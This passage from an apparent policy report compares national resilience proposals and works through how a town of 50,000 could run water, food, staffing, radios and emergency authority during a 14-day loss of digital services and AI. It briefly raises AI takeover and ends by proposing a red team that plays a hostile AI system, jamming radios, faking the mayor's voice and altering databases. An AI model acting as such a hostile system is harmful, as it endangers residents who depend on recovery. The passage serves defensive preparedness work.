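| Wider economy | Small firms, consumer services, local-government back offices | No fixed limit |

A function belongs in the top tier only if losing it for minutes or hours would directly threaten something fundamental, such as life or public order, and if it cannot acceptably run at a lower standard. The state would list the things each of these functions depends on, who supplies them and what would replace them. It would then rehearse the replacements on a published schedule, because Raieste and colleagues consider an untested fallback "a hope." They cite Estonia, which found a flaw in its identity cards in 2017 and suspended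 the certificates on some 750,000 of them. The country kept working because people had other ways to prove who they were.

The white paper also proposes total cyber defense, which applies the Nordic idea of total defense to computer skills. The state would plan for professionals, reservists, students and ordinary citizens as one workforce. Citizens would learn to check where a message came from before believing it. A law would let defenders act immediately against systems inside the country, and courts would review their actions afterward.

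These ideas would be useful in an AI failure, but the paper is about attackers who use AI, and it relies on AI to stop them. Defensive AI would contain minor incidents within preset rules, without waiting for a person. Many of the fallbacks are digital too. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Estonia builds cloud government backup in case of Russian invasion* (2026) describes a cloud copy of state systems that would let Estonia's government work from abroad. Like Ukraine's copies abroad, it would protect better against an army than against a software fault.

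The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* concluded in November 2026 that Britain was underprepared. The committee was concerned with hostile states and emergencies that set off others. Its summary mentions AI only because the head of MI5, the security service, said it was "supercharging" other risks. But the committee's practical recommendations would suit an AI failure quite well. It wants a legal duty on companies and public bodies to run regular stress tests, a course for senior leaders modeled on Finland's, and broadcast television kept on air. UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) adds reserves of medicines and food, and regional centers to connect national decisions with local work. According to London Emergencies Trust's *Lords report warns the UK is underprepared, and says resilience is everyone's business*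 (2026), the committee also recommends volunteer registers and community shelters.

AI researchers have also begun to take an interest in recovery. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It makes societal resilience a fourth area of research, alongside assessing risks, building safe systems and controlling them, because misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. Its goals include sharing reports of AI incidents, much as rival aircraft makers share accident data, and helping institutions recover from disruption. The agenda is explicitly not a policy, and it does not specify what stocks or staff a country should have.

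The table sorts the six proposals by the danger they address.

| Proposal | Attacks by people using AI | AI accidents | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson | Yes | Main concern | Set aside |
| Small Wars Journal | Main concern | Briefly | Mentioned as a possibility |
| Thomas and colleagues | As one tool of hostile states | No | No |
| Raieste and colleagues | Main concern | Only as failures of suppliers | No |
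| House of Lords National Resilience Committee | As something that worsens other threats | No | No |
| Casper and Mindermann | Yes | Yes | Left mostly to research on testing and control |

None of the six proposals prepares a society to live through an AI takeover. Gruetzemacher and RAND plan for loss of control, but they focus on detecting and containing the AI. Many measures, such as manual pumps, would help in every case. The proposals would fail in a takeover mainly where they assume that the defenders' own AI can still be trusted.

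### Measuring whether a country is ready

A government also needs to know whether its preparations are adequate. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, suggest borrowing a method from disaster research. Nobody can observe a country's resilience directly before a disaster, so researchers choose things they can count and use them as indicators. The framework has three groups:

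- **Vulnerability** covers conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services or poor public health.
- **Coping capacity** covers what people could use immediately after a shock, such as emergency services, medical stockpiles and cybersecurity professionals.
- **Adaptive capacity** covers longer-term measures, such as training programs and security standards.

Gandhi and colleagues applied the framework to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological attacks in Australia. They identified some weaknesses, including medical stockpiles and the government's own cybersecurity, but did not give the country an overall score. They could not say whether Australia was resilient enough because they had no agreed standard or comparable results from other countries. Much of their data came from international rankings, which show how countries compare but not whether any of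 them is ready. Some of the data was also out of date.

They considered adding loss of control but decided against it because it was not yet defined well enough to measure a society's capacity to deal with it. Their existing indicators would be a poor substitute. One possible measure of cybersecurity staff is the number of people who use GitHub, a site where programmers share code, but this would not count a retired engineer who can run a waterworks. Countries score higher on another group of indicators if they use AI to predict threats, so a country could improve its result by depending more on AI. That may be sensible against hackers, but it makes it harder to manage when the AI fails.

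Better indicators of independent human capacity would measure what people have recently done. A town could record the share of its pumps that staff had run by hand in the past year, or how long it took to reach every care home without using a phone. If a town were scored on skills, stocks, communications and authority, its lowest score would be a better guide to what it could do than the average. A town that scored 90 out of 100 on the first three but 10 for authority would average 70, although its staff could hardly act.

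### A town of 50,000 for 14 days

Suppose a town of 50,000 people loses its digital services for 14 days. It has no internet, mobile service or AI, and banks can't approve payments. The roads are open. Engineers keep the electricity on for most of the day by running the grid manually, and generators power essential buildings the rest of the time.

At 3 liters per person per day, the town needs this much drinking water:

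50,000 × 3 × 14 = 2.1 million liters.

That is 150,000 liters a day, or 15 loads in a 10,000-liter tanker. The Sphere standards, which aid agencies use, set a minimum of 15 liters per person per day once cooking and washing are included, which would take 75 loads. The town would do much better to keep its waterworks running by hand and save the tankers for breakdowns.

The residents need 1.4 billion kilocalories over the two weeks, at 2,000 a day each. A kilogram of grain provides about 3,500, so they need about 400 tonnes of grain, or 8 kilograms per person. Finland and Switzerland have enough food in reserve to supply every town on this scale, if people can process and deliver it without the ordering systems.

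Household supplies would give the town time to organize. If everyone followed the Swiss advice to store a week's food and nine liters of water, the town would have to find only 200 tonnes, but the water would run out after three days. Actual supplies would probably be smaller. In Finland, 54 percent of people say their household could manage for 72 hours. The same level of preparation here would cover less than 12 percent of the food needed.

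### Who would do the work

The staffing figures below are rough assumptions meant to show the scale. The town has 25 distribution points, one for every 2,000 residents. A round-the-clock job takes 168 hours a week, so it needs 4.2 people working 40 hours each. A daytime job needs 1.4 people to allow for days off.

| Task | On duty at once | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the water and sewage plants, day and night | 8 | 34 |
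| Run 25 distribution points | 150 | 210 |
| Operate radios at 30 sites, in two shifts | 30 | 84 |
| Visit 1,000 frail or isolated people daily, 15 per visitor | 67 | 94 |
| Drive, load and keep records | 50 | 70 |
| Total | 305 | 492 |

The table leaves out hospital staff, police and firefighters, who would do their usual work. The total is about 1 percent of the population, so the town could find enough people. Most could learn their tasks in a day or two, but the 34 at the water and sewage plants could not. If automation has left the town with only ten people who know the plants, untrained volunteers will not be able to fill the other 24 jobs, however many come forward.

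Switzerland's civil protection service has about 320 members per 50,000 residents, roughly two-thirds of what this town needs. Sweden's target of 16,000 civil conscripts by 2035 is equivalent to about 75 per 50,000 residents. Finland has almost 7,800 military reservists per 50,000 residents, far more than enough for the distribution points if there is no invasion.

### Paper, radios and signatures

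The staff need some information on paper. The waterworks needs maps of its pipes and valves, with instructions for manual operation. Care workers need the names, addresses and medication of the 1,000 people they visit. The town hall needs a list of what each store contains, and staff lists with home addresses because it cannot phone anyone. Somebody should reprint the lists that change every week and keep copies in two buildings.

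The Estonian tiers could miss some of these records. The population register belongs to the minimum viable state, but a town's list of elderly people who need help may be in a local-government back office, which is in the lowest tier. A person could still be registered while nobody knew to bring her insulin. A country that adopted the tiers would need to move such lists to a higher tier, or at least require towns to print them.

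The 30 radio sites would be the 25 distribution points, the town hall, the hospital, the waterworks, the fire station and the fuel depot. With the PACE method, the town might use phones first, then satellite phones, then voice radio, and finally messengers on bicycles. Voice radio and messengers matter most here because they need no outside company. Residents also need to hear from the town. According to Thomas and colleagues, American backup systems mainly serve emergency workers, and few households own a weather radio that could receive official warnings. Notices at the distribution points would reach most people within a day, because they have to go there for food.

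Finally, certain people need written permission to act. Before any emergency, the national government and the mayor could sign a short document that answers these questions:

- When does it take effect? For example, after the town has been unable to reach the national government for 12 hours.
- Who can use it? It should name the mayor and at least two deputies.
- What does it allow? It might permit them to open a nearby food reserve, buy fuel on credit, reassign town staff and disconnect a dangerous computer system.
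- Where does it stop? The mayor might release two days' food, about 57 tonnes, before a second official has to agree.
- When does it end? It could lapse after three days unless the town council renews it, and a court could review its use later.

No country in this comparison supplies the whole set.

| Need | What already exists |
|---|---|
| Food and fuel | Finland and Switzerland have large reserves; Sweden is rebuilding its food stocks |
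| Trained people | Swiss civil protection, Finnish fire brigades and reservists, and Ukrainian repair crews; Swedish civil conscription is only starting |
| Paper records | Mostly local initiative, such as the weekly patient printouts in Kongsberg, Norway |
| Radio links | National networks for the authorities, with less between neighborhoods |
| Ways to pay | Sweden's offline cards and its rules on cash |
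| Authority to act | Swiss cantons and Ukrainian municipalities can decide much for themselves, but Swiss fuel and food reserves need federal approval |

Sweden's offline cards and recommended cash would each cover about a week, together just enough for the two weeks. People without an eligible card would need help sooner, so the town should be ready to hand out food and record who received it.

The stocks are the most expensive part of the scheme, but countries have developed them furthest. Paper lists and signed permissions are very cheap but easy to neglect, probably because no agency has a budget or warehouse that depends on them.

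### An exercise with AI and networks off

The town could test its plan with a 72-hour exercise. Residents would know the month but not the day. Staff at the waterworks, the town hall, two care homes and five distribution points would stop using AI, phones and the internet. The normal systems would keep running in the background, and a safety team would watch them and step in if anyone was in danger.

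| Time | What the organizers do | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Tell staff to stop using AI and networks | Whether people know where to go |
| Hour 6 | Send a forged order to release fuel | Whether staff check who gave it |
| Hour 20 | Send home the mayor and the best waterworks operator | Whether deputies can take over |
| Hour 36 | Reveal that a stock list is wrong | Whether anyone has counted the goods |
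| Hour 72 | Reconnect the systems | Whether staff can enter the paper records correctly |

The last step deserves as much attention as the others, because records can be out of date when systems restart, as Delta's were in 2024. In the exercise, clerks would update a copy of the database, and organizers would compare that copy with what had happened.

The town should decide beforehand what counts as failure, or officials will be tempted to call any result a success. The time limits here are suggestions. The exercise fails if:

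- The safety team has to step in to protect the water supply or a patient.
- Someone on the visiting list goes more than 24 hours without a visit.
- A message from the town hall takes over two hours to reach every participating site.
- Staff obey the forged order.
- An urgent decision waits more than an hour because nobody present may make it.
- Staff can finish an essential task only by using a system that is supposed to be off.
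- The updated database contains a wrong dose of medicine.

A three-day exercise cannot show how people would cope in the second week, when they are tired and supplies are low. Organizers can estimate some of this by recording hours worked and fuel used. For example, if the generators burn 1,000 liters in three days, they will need about 4,700 liters for fourteen days.

One success would also prove little. If the plan had a 20 percent chance of failing, it would still pass a single exercise four times out of five. The town would need 11 exercises to have a 90 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, since

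1 − 0.8<sup>11</sup> ≈ 0.91.

At one exercise a year, that would take more than a decade. If 11 similar towns ran the same exercise, the country could learn as much in a year, although local differences would make the results harder to compare. The national government would also get an estimate of how much a shutdown would harm people, which officials need for deciding when to order one.

The exercise described so far tests the response to an accident, with one forged order added. To prepare for a hostile AI system, organizers would need a separate team that tries to obstruct the recovery, as the hackers did in Ukraine in 2015. The team could jam a radio channel, imitate the mayor's voice or alter a database shortly before the weekly printing. It should also have access to everything about the plan that the town stores on its computers, because a hostile system inside the network could read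 it. If this access lets the team stop the food deliveries, the town should change the plan and keep the new details on paper.
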